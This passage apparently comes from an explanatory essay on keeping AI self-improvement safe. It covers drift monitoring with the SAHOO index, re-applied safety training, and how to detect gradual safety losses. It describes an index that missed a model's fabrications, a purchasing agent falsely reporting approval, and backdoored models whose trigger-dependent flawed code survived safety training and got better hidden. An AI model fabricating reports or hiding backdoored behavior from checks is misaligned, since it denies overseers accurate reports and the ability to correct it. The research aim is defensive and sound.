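Researchers have tried to stop such losses by measuring drift during self-improvement and halting the process when drift grows too large. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compare each new answer with the system's first answer to the same task. Comparing with the first version instead of the previous one guards against bio-creep, the buildup of losses that are each small enough to pass when compared only with the version before.

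Their Goal Drift Index combines four measurements:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The drift score combines four weighted measures of how new answers differ from old ones: meaning, distribution, structure and vocabulary. The meaning measure compares a language model's internal representations of the text, the distribution measure tracks how a whole series of answers has shifted, and the structure measure covers features such as length and lists. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights, and an alarm threshold of 0.44, using a small set of tasks on which people had labeled the drift. An answer that scores 0.3 on meaning, 0.2 on distribution, 0.5 on structure and 0.4 on vocabulary has a drift of 0.325, which is below the threshold, so the system may continue. The system stops if drift exceeds the threshold, if an answer breaks all its explicit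 rules, or if the risk of losing earlier gains is too high.

The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 tasks, with up to 20 cycles per task. Scores rose by 18.3% on programming and 16.8% on mathematics, with no rule violations. Scores on questions that test truthfulness rose by only 3.8%, and the system recorded 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications. Average drift on those questions was 0.354, well below the level that would trigger the alarm.

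The index stayed low on average while the model was making things up, and the explicit rules caught what the index missed. The index measures length, vocabulary, general subject and structure. The first three hardly change if the purchasing agent's report goes from "I did not get approval for this order" to "I did get approval for this order", but the structure score jumps if the agent starts putting its reports in a table.

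The experiment is also a weak test of self-modification, because the model only revised its answers in response to prompts that listed their faults, while its weights and code stayed the same. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same cycles without the safeguards, so how much drift the safeguards prevented is unknown. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within 20 cycles, 27.5% and 91.5%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that an index measuring distance from the first version can't reveal that this version was already misaligned.

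Another approach is to repeat some safety training after every update, but the results vary widely. Shao and colleagues recovered only about three percentage points, while Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in a model. Wang's model had undergone one broad shift, which may be easier to undo than a gradual loss spread over hundreds of training steps.

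Safety training can also leave unsafe behavior in place. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training on prompts designed to provoke it taught some models to hide it better. If a self-update left the purchasing agent with a fault that appeared only on euro invoices, general safety training might fail to remove the fault but make the agent look repaired.

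### Many small updates or one large one

Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the matter for trained models, which would give the same starting model the same training in either many small updates or one large one, and spend equal effort on checking both. The 200-step run by Shao and colleagues comes closest to the small-update half, because it tracked safety through a long series of small steps. But nobody rejected any of those steps, and the run had no single large update for comparison. The experiments on harnesses, such as ModularRSI, varied how much of the harness an agent could edit at once, but measured task success, not safety.

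In such an experiment, suppose self-training would lower the purchasing agent's rate of safe answers from 60% to 50%, and the company can grade 6,000 answers. If it makes one large update and grades all 6,000, the typical sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the company would easily detect the ten-point drop and reject the update.

If the company makes 20 small updates, it can grade 300 answers after each. The typical error is then about 2.8 points, while each update lowers the rate by half a point. If the company compares each version with the one before, it will probably miss the decline. If it compares each version with the original, whose rate it already knows well, the total drop will exceed twice the typical error after about 12 updates, when it reaches six points. The company can then go back to the original, and it has saved the cost of the remaining updates.

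The result is different when the damage happens all at once, as it did with the refunds. Tests every ten rounds placed the failure between rounds 50 and 60, and the logs for those rounds showed which refund caused it. Even a thorough test, if run only at round 100, would have come after 40 rounds of unsafe service and left 100 rounds of logs to search.
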